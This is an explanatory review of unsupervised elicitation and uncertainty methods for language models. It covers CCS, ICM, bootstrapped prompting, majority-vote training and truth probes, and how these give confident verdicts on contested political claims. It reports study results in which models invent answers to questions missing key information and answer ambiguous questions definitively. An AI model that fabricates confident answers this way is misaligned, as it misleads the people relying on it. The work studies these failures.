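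The "sun" poems, on which ICM did no better than guessing, are one example. Wen and colleagues say ICM failed because a liking for the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem. Yet the intended labels may well have been coherent, since a model that had seen a hundred pairs in which the "sun" poem won could plausibly predict the next. Labels based on rhyme or mood might be coherent too, and the score does not favour one person's taste over another's.

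Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On a set of paired chatbot replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. They point out that someone without correct labels would not know when to stop the search.

Their own method, bootstrapped few-shot labelling, takes much less compute. The model first labels some items without examples. The researchers put eight of these predictions into a prompt as examples, four "true" and four "false", and have the model label a new batch. They then use predictions from that batch as examples in a longer prompt. When they also removed contradictions between rounds, the method recovered 83% to 100% of the accuracy gained from prompting with correct labels. They acknowledge that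 all their data sets had objective answers.

The final truth score is a difference between two log-probabilities, so it can be close to zero. But every example in the prompt has a definite label. A variant keeps only the most confident predictions as examples, which would exclude unsettled questions if the model were unsure about them. It would not exclude a political claim that the model had confidently labelled "true" in the first round.

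### Coherence when the model is undecided

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a common account of several of these methods in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define a deterministic policy as a list with exactly one response to each question. A policy's coherence is the log probability that the pretrained model assigns to the whole list, with each response conditioned on the earlier ones. They argue that bootstrapping approximately samples coherent policies, and that ICM optimises a close variant of coherence in which each response is conditioned on all the others.

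In their example, a model predicts which sauce someone uses on burgers and on fries. It assigns 30% probability to mayonnaise on both and 17.5% to each of four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, so it is the most coherent policy, even though mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries (35% to 30% in each case). The output is "mayonnaise, mayonnaise", which does not show that the model gave this combination a 70% chance of being wrong.

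Because finding the best policy directly is too hard, Qiu and colleagues repeatedly resample one response given the rest. A parameter β controls how strongly this process favours coherent policies. At β = 1, the process reproduces the model's own probabilities, so mayonnaise on both comes up in 30% of samples. Raising each probability to the power β and rescaling increases that share to 79% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. If two policies are exactly tied for best, a very high β leaves each with about half the samples. On political claims, one run might then return consistently left-wing answers and another consistently right-wing ones, and the uncertainty would be visible only by comparing the runs.

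An experiment in the paper suggests that answers converge in this way. Qiu and colleagues ran 2,048 rounds of resampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on twelve scientific and four emotional questions. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as a "sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues call the set-up lightly cherry-picked and report less consistent results from two other set-ups. The experiment also measured style, so it is only weak evidence that a model would adopt a single political outlook.

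Their main theorem doesn't cover indecision either. It gives a worst-case guarantee for accuracy, defined as the chance that a policy's response matches the correct one. If "yes" is correct with 60% probability, always answering "yes" has the highest accuracy, and a deterministic policy can't express that the probability was only 60%.

Coherence could be the right standard for moral questions. Qiu and colleagues compare their method to reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for the result of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together. They write that people recognised slavery as immoral partly because it was inconsistent with principles of innate human rights. If this process led everyone to the same moral outlook, a confident verdict on the right to strike might be justified. But Qiu and colleagues leave open whether coherence and the model's training data determine a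 unique equilibrium. If there are several, the method will present one of them as the answer.

### Training on the model's own votes

Label-free reinforcement learning changes the model itself by making rewarded answers more likely. When correct answers are unavailable, a common approach is to sample several answers to a question and give a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the most frequent one and 0 to the rest. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward.

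He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the effect. Suppose that the majority answer has probability p, and that a penalty of strength β discourages large changes to the model. (This β is unrelated to the one in coherence optimization.) If an update fully optimised the reward, the new probability would be

p × e^(1/β) / [p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p].

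With β at 1, a 60/40 split becomes 80/20 after one such update, 92/8 after two and 97/3 after three. Real updates are smaller, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still converges to 100%, provided that it stays the majority answer and each update makes it more likely. If a model's guesses about the village are 40% for one district, 35% for another and 25% for a third, this training will make it certain of the first. If there is an exact tie, chance differences in the early samples may decide the winner.

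Entropy-minimising training rewards the model for having little uncertainty, without needing a vote. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so it scores almost as badly as an even split, which has 1 bit. He et al. used a reward of this type to train a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether that preference was right or wrong.

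Rewarding the model's preferred answer is useful when that answer is usually right. In larger experiments, training on majority votes at first worked as well as training on correct answers. The reward then kept rising while accuracy fell, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to interactions between problems and finds that it is worse when the original model is more uncertain. Removing a direction that the problems shared prevented the collapse, but it doesn't change the reward for a single 60/40 question, which still favours certainty.

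Other work addresses cases where the majority answer is wrong. *Dual Consensus* (2026) adds a second stage of voting to avoid wrong majorities, but it still selects one answer to reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies when votes can replace verified answers, and describes when label-free training works as an open question. Better voting does not solve the separate problem of questions that have no correct answer.

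Chen and colleagues' system could generate questions that have no settled answer. One copy of the model writes problems and another solves them. The writer is rewarded when some but not all of the solver's answers match the majority. This is a sensible way to find arithmetic problems of the right difficulty, and accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79% to 95%. But a question about the right to strike that split the solver's answers 60/40 would also earn the writer a full reward, and the solver would then learn to give the same answer every time.

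### A confidence term for weak supervision

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels. A student that simply imitates its teacher will copy the teacher's mistakes, so the paper adds a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the loss as training the student on a blend of the teacher's label and the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1, usually with a weight of one half each.

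Suppose the teacher is undecided and gives a label of 0.5, and the rounding threshold is also 0.5. A student that starts at 0.51 rounds its own prediction up to 1, so its target is 0.75. A student that starts at 0.49 rounds down to 0, so its target is 0.25. The two students almost agreed with each other and with the teacher, but they end up with very different predictions. The teacher's label still keeps them from reaching certainty, while nothing in majority-vote training does.

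The term can greatly improve accuracy. On language tasks with the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the student recovered nearly 80% of the performance gap with the term, up from about 25% without it. In later work, *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) finds only a slight gain in its own setting, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) reports that the term needs careful tuning early in training.

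The Bregman paper's alternative applies reverse cross-entropy to the labels the teacher is least confident about. By its formula, this loss is the same whatever the student predicts when the label is exactly 0.5. When the label is 0.51, the loss varies only slightly with the student's prediction, but it is still lowest when the student is certain. All these results concern questions with correct answers. Canavan and colleagues note that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to those of the unsupervised methods they examined, but they did not test weak-to-strong methods on normative claims.

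### Room for a third outcome

Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to CCS because, with the consistency loss alone, a probe gets a perfect score by outputting 0.5 for both halves of every pair, including the one about 22 + 59. A proper scoring rule would penalise needless uncertainty without rewarding overconfidence, but it requires knowing which answers were right. Without labels, it is hard for an objective to penalise a 0.5 only when the model knows the answer.

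Adding "unsettled" as a third label leads to the same difficulty. If ICM labelled every item "unsettled", the labels would be almost perfectly predictable, since a model that had seen 99 such labels would predict the hundredth. Wen and colleagues' check for contradictions prevents the search from labelling everything "true", because two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right. The check would not prevent it from labelling everything "unsettled", because there is no contradiction in two answers both being unsettled.

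Human labels could prevent this. For comparison, Canavan and colleagues trained some probes with a target of 0.5 for normative claims and included examples labelled "indeterminate" in some prompts. Both approaches require someone to identify normative claims in advance, so neither is unsupervised. Correct labels on easy maths problems would be easier to collect, and would stop a method from classifying everything as unsettled. But they include no examples of unsettled questions, so the method would still have to find the boundary between settled and unsettled questions by itself.

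One could also repeat the procedure and abstain where the results differ, much as El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner abstains where its hypotheses disagree. This would have revealed a problem in the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, where CCS runs with different starting weights learned different things. It would probably have failed with Alice, because the runs mostly learned the same thing, her opinion. Requiring all low-loss probes to agree would mean always abstaining, since Farquhar and colleagues' theorems imply that on every question at least one of them disagrees.

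In majority-vote training, a developer could withhold the reward unless, say, 80% of the samples agree. A question that splits the samples 60/40 would then produce no update, but the model's answers to it might still change through training on other questions. When He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of six maths problems, its answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. The same kind of spillover could make a model more confident about a question the developer had deliberately left out.

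Finally, an objective could set a fixed penalty for abstaining, as Chow did for cheque-reading machines. Suppose the CCS loss were c for each item that the probe left undecided. In the example with 60 maths items and 40 political claims, answering the maths and abstaining on the politics would give an average loss of 0.006 + 0.4c. This is lower than the loss from splitting everything 0.9 and 0.1 only if c is below 0.01, and lower than the loss from abstaining on everything only if c is above 0.01, so no penalty produces the desired result. If the best available direction gave the political claims only 0.8 and 0.2, any penalty between 0.01 and 0.04 would work. A penalty for abstaining can therefore help only if the model's activations separate political claims less sharply than maths.

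## A controlled test: maths problems mixed with political claims

Canavan and colleagues built a real data set like the imaginary mixture of 60 maths solutions and 40 political claims, and published their results in February 2026. They tested whether elicitation methods give confident scores to claims a model can settle and uncertain scores to claims it can't. To their knowledge, nobody had tested unsupervised methods this way before. The political claims stand in for their main concern, which is fuzzy research questions that a model doesn't know enough to answer.

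### The data

The maths items come from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems like the one about the pencils. Wen and colleagues had gathered solutions written by language models, and Canavan and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem.

The political items come from Political Ideologies, a public collection of statements typical of liberals or conservatives. The researchers used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to write a question for each statement to answer, which gave the items the same form as the maths problems. The model also reworded the statements to leave only claims that nobody could mark as objectively right or wrong. For example, one question is "How should the right to bear arms be treated under the law?", and the answer is that the law should treat it as fundamental to personal liberty and self-defence.

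Every item gave the question, then the claim, then the unfinished sentence "I think this claim is". The researchers wanted very high truth scores for correct solutions, very low ones for incorrect solutions and intermediate ones for political claims. A method could train on unlabelled items from the mixture, but the items weren't marked to show which had objective answers. The model was Llama 3.1 70B without post-training, so it had learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant. It had to answer without reasoning first.

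### The methods

| Method | Labels it uses | How it produces a truth score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | None | Compares the probabilities of "true" and "false" after the bare prompt |
| Random few-shot prompt | Random ones | Does the same after several randomly labelled examples |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompt | The model's own | Takes its examples from earlier rounds of prompting |
| Random probe | None | Uses a random direction in the activations |
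| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | None | Finds a direction that gives the halves of each contrast pair confident, opposite scores |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | None | Finds the direction along which contrast pairs vary most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Number comparisons | Trains on statements that one number is larger than another |
| Combined probe | Number comparisons | Adds the CCS loss on the mixture to the easy-to-hard loss |
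| Consensus-weighted ensemble | None | Adds up many probes, reversing those that mostly disagree with the rest |
| Easy-to-hard-weighted ensemble | Number comparisons | Adds up many probes, favouring those that do well on number comparisons |
| Labelled few-shot prompt (ceiling) | Correct ones, plus "indeterminate" | Uses correctly labelled examples from the mixture |
| Labelled probe (ceiling) | Correct ones, plus 0.5 for political claims | Trains on the labelled mixture |

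Bootstrapping replaces internal coherence maximization (ICM), which was too slow. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end graphics processors to label 256 items with ICM, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. They also found that the random few-shot prompt is a strong baseline. On ordinary data sets, it achieved between 53% and 93% of the accuracy gain from many correctly labelled examples. Even wrongly labelled examples help show the model the task and its format.

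Canavan and colleagues proposed the combined probe and the ensembles themselves. The combined probe is meant to address a weakness in each of its parts. An unsupervised method finds concepts that are prominent in the data of interest, but they may be the wrong ones, and a probe trained on an easy task may not work on a harder one. Training on both could rule out a direction that tracks, say, one party's opinions, because it should be useless for comparing numbers. However, the number comparisons include no unsettled questions, and the CCS part of the loss still rewards confidence on the political claims.

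The most prominent concept may be the wrong one, so the ensembles combine many directions, one of which may represent truth. Canavan and colleagues used 128 or 256 directions, either random or taken from the leading principal components. Under consensus weighting, each new probe labels the training data and gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the existing ensemble on more than half of the items, and −1 otherwise.

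The other weighting uses each probe's AUROC on the number comparisons. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. With the paper's settings, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of a probe at 0.5. But if the other 255 probes are all at 0.5, the probe at 0.9 has only 18% of the total weight.

An ensemble's total score can indicate uncertainty, because the scores cancel when its members disagree. Suppose each of 128 probes scores an input +1 or −1. If they split 100 to 28 on a maths solution, the total is 72, and if they split evenly on a political claim, it is 0. This works only if the probes disagree more about politics than about maths. If most of them respond to the same partisan difference, their scores on political claims add up instead of cancelling.

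Two choices helped the unsupervised probes. Such a probe finds a direction but doesn't determine which end of it means "true", so the researchers picked whichever end gave the higher AUROC. They also read the activations from the layer where CCS had done best on ordinary GSM8K problems. Both choices require correct labels, which someone using these methods in practice wouldn't have.

### The relative-confidence measure

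AUROC shows whether a method ranks correct maths solutions above incorrect ones. To compare its confidence on maths and politics, Canavan and colleagues defined a second measure. If G stands for the truth scores on GSM8K and P for those on the political claims, relative confidence is

½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of G − mean of P)²].

The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of both sets of scores, so the measure is the share of the total variance that comes from differences among the maths scores. It approaches 1 if the maths scores are widely spread and the political scores all lie close to the maths average.

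If both sets of scores have a variance of 4 and the same mean, the method spreads the political claims as widely as the maths solutions, and relative confidence is 2 / (2 + 2), or 0.5. If the political scores have a variance of only 0.4, relative confidence rises to 2 / (2 + 0.2), or 0.91, which is close to the desired pattern. If the means are also 4 apart, the last term adds 4 to the denominator, and relative confidence falls to 2 / 6.2, or 0.32.

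Multiplying all of a method's scores by ten doesn't change this measure, so it works for comparing prompts and probes whose scores have different scales. Reversing a probe's direction doesn't change it either, so choosing the favourable direction helped only the AUROC figures.

Relative confidence can be low because the political scores vary widely or because their mean differs from that of the maths scores. When the means are equal, a value below 0.6 implies that the political scores have more than two thirds of the variance of the maths scores. When the means differ, the value can be low even if every political claim gets the same score. For example, if the maths scores have a variance of 4 around a mean of 0, and every political claim scores exactly 3, relative confidence is 0.47. It seems right to penalise this, because if correct solutions score 2 and incorrect ones score −2, a political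 claim at 3 looks more certainly true than correct arithmetic.

The measure also misses some errors. Suppose correct solutions score 5, incorrect ones score 1 and every political claim scores 3. Relative confidence is then a perfect 1, but a user who treats any positive score as "true" would accept every political claim. A few extreme scores can also have a large effect. If 90% of the political claims score 0 and the rest score +6 or −6 equally often, their variance is 3.6. If the variance on the maths problems is 4, relative confidence is 0.53, even though the method was confident about only 10% of the political claims.

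Neither measure tests calibration.

### High scores on maths, similar confidence on politics

Some of the methods ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%. Even at 60%, the standard deviation of the political scores would be 82% as large as that of the maths scores, if the means were equal. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Canavan and colleagues write that the methods were often at least as confident on the political claims as on the maths.

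Canavan and colleagues illustrate three ways the methods failed. CCS mostly separated the examples by source, with maths on one side and politics on the other. A contrast pair contains the same claim twice, and subtracting the averages is meant to remove everything except the claim's truth. But the averages come from the whole mixture, so the subtraction can leave a difference between the sources. Suppose that, along some direction, the "true" version of each maths item lies 3 units above the "false" version, and the gap for political claims is 1 unit. The average gap is 2, so subtracting it leaves +1 for every maths item and −1 for every political claim.

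A probe along this direction can then label every maths solution true and every political claim false with high confidence. Farquhar and colleagues proved that such a sorting gives as low a CCS loss as sorting by truth. If the scores within each source have a variance of 0.1, relative confidence is only about 0.05.

One possible remedy is to group similar items and subtract a separate average for each group. In the example, this would remove the difference between maths and politics. Canavan and colleagues tried the technique on maths problems whose prompts included a professor's opinion. It barely helped, and they did not try it on all their data sets. Grouping would also leave any difference between liberal and conservative claims in place, so the probe could still become confident about politics.

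The result for CCS also depends on how researchers run it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that choosing the training run with the lowest loss can select a probe that has learned nothing about the claims. Such a probe had a loss of about 0.0001, compared with about 0.01 for probes that tracked truth. Before the selection rule was changed, the AUROC in one test varied between 0.43 and 0.98 depending on the data split. The new rule favours runs whose scores vary widely across items. It would not exclude a probe that separates items by source, because that probe's scores for maths problems and political claims are far apart.

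The second failure was weak performance on the maths itself, as with the ensemble of principal components weighted by their success on number comparisons. A direction that detects whether 61 is larger than 74 may not detect a mistake in the third line of a word problem. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements do carry over to short question answering in capable models, but cautions that they probably capture a mixture of objective facts and widely accepted beliefs. Such a probe could give a popular political opinion a high score even without a confidence term in its loss.

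Bootstrapped few-shot prompting failed in the third way. It did well on the maths problems but labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct. This is the most worrying of the three results, because a test on maths alone would miss it.

The procedure can turn a slight preference into a consistent one. If the model's first round of labels marks a few more liberal than conservative claims as "true", the examples in the next prompt will have the same imbalance, and the model can continue the pattern. This outcome fits Qiu and colleagues' account of bootstrapping as a search for coherent answers. If the model's initial preference leads every run to favour the liberal claims, comparing runs won't reveal that the question was unsettled.

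Political leaning is also prominent for these models in general. The paper's other two challenges are unbalanced training sets and features more prominent than truth. In one test of such features, almost every method sorted political statements by leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

The labelled probe, by contrast, ranked the maths solutions well and was much less confident about the political claims, as desired. A single direction in the activations can therefore do the task when given labels, so missing information does not explain why the other probes failed. But the labelled probe was trained on political claims with a target of 0.5, so it may have learned to recognise political text.

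The labelled prompt has a different drawback. Its examples include the answer "indeterminate", but the truth score compares only the probabilities of "true" and "false". A model that gives 90% to "indeterminate", 8% to "true" and 2% to "false" gets a score of ln 4, or about 1.4, the same as a model that gives 80% to "true" and 20% to "false". A user who wanted to know whether the model treats a claim as unsettled would also need to look at the probability of "indeterminate".

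### Problems with the design

Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing school maths with political claims is unrealistic, and that the sharp difference between the two caused some methods to sort inputs by source. This makes the CCS result the hardest to generalise. Real research questions that a model can and cannot settle would probably look much more alike, so CCS would be less able to sort them by such a difference, though it might sort them by another.

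The sharp difference also makes the test too easy to pass. A method could get a high relative confidence by giving middling scores to anything with political vocabulary, without detecting which questions are unsettled. A better test would keep the subject the same and vary whether the question is settled. It could mix normative political claims with factual ones, or ordinary maths problems with copies that lack a necessary number, such as the price of the pencils when the question asks for their total cost.

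The wording of the prompt may also affect the scores. Someone who writes "I think this claim is" after a maths solution is probably judging whether it is correct, but after a claim about gun law the same words introduce an opinion, often a firm one. Llama 3.1 70B had been trained only to continue text, so a high probability of "true" may partly reflect what such a writer would probably say next. A prompt that asked whether the claim had an objective answer could produce different scores.

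Political claims are also an imperfect substitute for questions whose answers the model hasn't learned. A model's training data contains many arguments about gun law, and each side's views are easy to predict. The data contains almost nothing about a village of a few hundred people. If the methods are confident about politics because they pick up a party's opinions, they might be less confident about the village, where no such opinions exist. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates the correctness of an answer from the answerability of a question, and uses different prompts to ask models about their ability to answer and about false premises in the question. Success on one doesn't imply success on the other, so the maths and politics experiment can't establish how these methods handle questions whose answers the model hasn't learned.

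Some normative claims are more contested than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) studies "ethical truth" as one kind of truth, using a labelled collection of everyday moral judgements. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to torture someone for fun, and a high truth score for that claim wouldn't obviously be overconfident. Some of the political claims may also have broad support. Relative confidence treats all of them alike. It would be more informative to compare scores for claims that divide people evenly with scores for claims that most people accept.

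The experiment used only one model, from 2024, which could not reason before answering. A model that writes out its reasoning might notice that a claim about what the law should do has no factual answer, but it might still give one. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on problems with missing information. Even when the model explicitly identified the missing premise in its reasoning, it went on to invent an answer more than 40% of the time. *AbstentionOPSD* attributes this to training that mostly rewards giving a final answer. Those problems were not political, and larger models may do better.

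Canavan and colleagues also left out fine-tuning and weak-to-strong methods. Fine-tuning on bootstrapped labels can work well on ordinary data. When Shrivastava and colleagues combined it with a check for contradictions, it achieved 91% to 99% of the improvement from fine-tuning on correct labels. In the mixed data set, however, the labels would mark liberal answers as true, and fine-tuning would probably teach the model to do the same.

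The check for contradictions could make matters worse. For a maths problem with several proposed solutions, it labels the highest-scoring one "true" if its score is above zero, and labels any solution with a different answer "false". The same rule, applied to opposing answers about gun law, would label one of them "true" whenever either scored above zero. Canavan and colleagues suggest that others try more sophisticated consistency checks. To help here, a check would have to allow for neither answer being correct.

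### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication or critique of the experiment as of December 2026, although the code and data are public. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new elicitation methods on data with problems like these. They add that a method that passes could still fail on a real task for reasons nobody anticipated.

A different probe is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. Shrivastava and colleagues report early results for a probe that borrows ICM's idea of mutual predictability. It did about as well as CCS on ordinary data sets, and often came close to a probe trained on correct labels. They weren't surprised, because both methods look for a direction that separates two groups of items by a wide margin. Liberal and conservative claims would also form two well-separated groups.

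Jiaxin Wen, the first author of the ICM paper, is more optimistic about the general approach. In a forum discussion, Wen wrote that unsupervised and weakly supervised methods "definitely have the potential to scale to the superhuman regime". Wen also suggested that researchers can find workarounds that provide objective answers for some superhuman tasks. Those answers could reveal overconfidence about difficult facts, but no workaround will provide an objective answer about gun law.

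## Measurements: can unsettled questions be recognised from activations or outputs?

Canavan and colleagues' labelled probe may have succeeded only by recognising political text, so its success doesn't show that the model contained information about which claims were unsettled. Other researchers have looked for this information directly, either in a model's activations or in how its answers vary.

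### Probes with a third answer

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes to sort statements into "true", "false" and "neither". A statement counts as "neither" if the model's knowledge gives too little support to both it and its negation. They tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

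The true and false statements are about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. The "neither" statements had to be about things no model could have learned, so the researchers used a program to generate new names from the letter patterns of real ones, then removed any that existed. One such statement is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." About half the statements of each kind contain "not".

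This probe reads every token of a statement, while most truth probes read only the last. It does so because the truth of "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't show in the activations before the country appears. It combines three linear probes, one for each label, and converts their scores into three probabilities.

These probabilities may be miscalibrated, so the researchers added conformal prediction, which turns a probe's output into a set of plausible labels. They set aside about a fifth of the statements for calibration and calculated how badly the probe's output fitted the correct label of each one:

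[1 − (probability of the label − highest probability of any other label)] / 2.

This misfit is 0 if the probe is certain and right, and 1 if it is certain and wrong. For a new statement, the method calculates the misfit of each of the three labels. It includes a label in the set if more than about 10% of the calibration statements had a misfit at least as high.

Suppose the probe gives 0.7 to "true", 0.2 to "false" and 0.1 to "neither". The misfits of these labels are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.8. If 40% of the calibration statements had a misfit of at least 0.25, but only 4% had one of at least 0.75, the set contains only "true". The probe abstains when the set contains several labels, which can happen if its probabilities are close together, or when the set is empty, which can happen if the statement is unusual.

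The set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average, even if the probe's probabilities are wrong. Chow's rejection rule gives no such guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if new statements resemble the calibration statements, so calibrating on statements about cities and medicines gives no guarantee for statements about the right to strike. Because the guarantee is an average, the sets could also contain the correct label more often for true statements than for "neither" ones.

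The table compares the three-class probe with a common binary probe, whose direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing.

| Subject of the statements | Three-class probe (average over 16 models) | Binary probe (range over 16 models) |
|---|---|---|
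| Cities | 0.96 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Medicines | 0.79 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| Words | 0.87 | 0.36 to 0.42 |

This comparison favours the three-class probe because its training data included statements labelled "neither", while the binary probe was trained only on true and false statements. The researchers counted the binary probe as answering "neither" if its conformal set was empty or contained both labels, which happens when its score is intermediate.

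Even so, the binary probe's errors are informative, because Canavan and colleagues wanted unsettled claims to get middling scores, and most statements about the invented cities didn't. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe put 66% of these statements under "false", 7% under "true" and 27% under "neither". With the chat version, it put 79% under "true" and 2% under "neither". A direction that separates true statements from false ones can therefore give confident scores to statements the model has no information about, and whether it scores them as true or false seems to be accidental.

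The models' own answers were often no better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also gave each model a multiple-choice prompt that included options for "neither". The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B classified 94% of the statements about invented words as false and almost none as "neither". Since half of those statements contain "not", it must have called most of the affirmative statements false and most of the negated ones too. Its prompted answers on the word data scored 0.20, while the three-class probe on the same model scored 0.91. The model's activations therefore contained information about which words were invented that its answers did not reflect.

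### Strange names or missing knowledge

A probe could learn to detect that an invented name like "Staakess" is an unfamiliar string of letters, rather than that there are no facts about it. The three-class probe transferred between subjects. After training on words, for example, it averaged 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines. But the researchers generated the invented names in all three sets in the same way, so a probe that detected unfamiliar strings would also transfer.

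The label in the Staakess example is open to question. Both the city and the country are invented, and a model that has learned the names of all the world's countries has good grounds to call the statement false, because no country is called Marbate.

Real but obscure names would make a better test, but the data sets mostly exclude them. Cities had to have at least 30,000 inhabitants, which rules out the village of a few hundred people, and the researchers dropped medicines and diseases whose names were missing from large collections of ordinary text. A detector of strange names would miss the village if its name looks like that of any other village. It would also miss the claim about the right to strike, because every word in that claim is familiar.

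In one of the paper's illustrations, the "neither" probe did not react to a sentence that makes no factual claim. The researchers regard this as a success because they wanted the probe to respond only where a statement makes a claim. This is one sentence in one model, but it gives some reason to doubt that a probe trained on invented names would respond to normative claims.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that researchers still need to check whether their invented statements capture how models represent unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts. They suggest using events from after a model's training, or texts that reflect human uncertainty.

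They also tested whether models use the directions that the probes found. Just before the end of a statement, they shifted a model's activations along a direction and measured whether the correct ending became more or less likely compared with a random one of the same length. Shifts along the three-class probe's direction for truth had a clear effect. But the comparison covered only directions for truth, so the model might not use the "neither" signal that the probe can read.

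### Features for familiar names

Studies of models' internal features provide better evidence on this last point. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's activations into a large number of features, many of them interpretable. In Gemma 2 models, they found some features that were active for names the model recognised and others for names it didn't. The same features distinguished known from unknown athletes, films, cities and songs. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made the chat model refuse questions about well-known people, and strengthening the one for known names made it invent facts about people who don't exist.

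*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The refusal features stayed active when the researchers asked about an invented name, but not when they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays.

These interventions show that the models use a signal about familiarity, which a probe alone can't establish. But a model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about its bearer. When the Anthropic researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. They think the model recognised his name well enough to suppress the refusal, though it couldn't recall his papers. A village name that appeared twice in the training text might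 cause the same problem if the model recognised it without having learned which district the village is in.

### Uncertainty in a model's answers

Measures based on outputs need no access to activations. The simplest use the probability of the answer, but this can be misleading when one answer has many wordings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to address this. It samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other.

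Suppose a model answers the question about the village ten times, naming one district five times, a second three times and a third twice. If each group's probability matches its share of the samples, the semantic entropy is about 1.5 bits. If all ten answers name the same district, the entropy is zero. Sample agreement is a simpler alternative that measures the share of answer pairs that agree. In the first case, 14 of the 45 pairs agree, or 31%.

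These measures work best if a model varies its answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge and repeats it otherwise. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests what happens when uncertainty has another source. Its dataset contains 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single correct answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one that lacks information needed to answer it. GPT-5 drafted the questions and people checked them. The ambiguous ones were hard to write, and the checkers edited 218 of the 592 drafts and rejected another 26.

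The researchers made questions ambiguous by removing a key detail. In an example from their instructions to GPT-5, a question about a language spoken in the Jammu region becomes "Which Indo-Aryan language, mainly spoken in that region, is officially recognized in India?" The study counts any definite answer as an error, because the appropriate response is to ask which region the person means.

The main experiment tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The score, called the prediction rejection ratio, reflects how much accuracy improves when the least certain answers are withheld. A measure scores 1 if it ranks answers as well as someone who knew which were wrong, and 0 if using it is no better than withholding answers at random. On questions with a single answer, the measures averaged between 0.45 and 0.64 across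 the five models. When the researchers mixed in the ambiguous questions, the averages fell to between 0.34 and 0.45. Semantic entropy, for example, fell from 0.59 to 0.44.

The drop occurred because the models usually stuck to one interpretation. Their uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on ordinary questions they got wrong. Withholding the most uncertain answers would therefore remove ordinary mistakes first and leave many answers to ambiguous questions in place.

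Semantic entropy had the opposite problem on questions with several correct answers, where it scored only 0.43. Asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, a model that can produce both answers might give each half the time. The semantic entropy is then one bit, even though both answers are correct. Semantic entropy can therefore be high because the model can give several correct answers, and low because it has overlooked an ambiguity.

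GPT-4.1's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers on single-answer questions with an AUROC of 0.92, by far the best of the 16 measures. The AUROC fell to 0.66 when the ambiguous questions were included. GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors on the single-answer questions, but it gave a definite answer to all 539 ambiguous ones, which counted as errors, so about 95% of the errors in the mixed set were on ambiguous questions. The lower AUROC therefore mostly shows how poorly its confidence distinguished ambiguous questions from those it answered correctly.

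Newer models did somewhat better. The researchers tested two reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, with the five measures that don't require token probabilities. When ambiguous questions were added, the rejection ratio for stated confidence fell only from 0.63 to 0.58 on GPT-5.4 and from 0.48 to 0.39 on GPT-5.6. Stated confidence was the best of the five measures on the mixed questions for both models. Asking a model to estimate the chance that an answer is correct may prompt it to reconsider the question, which sampling more answers doesn't do.

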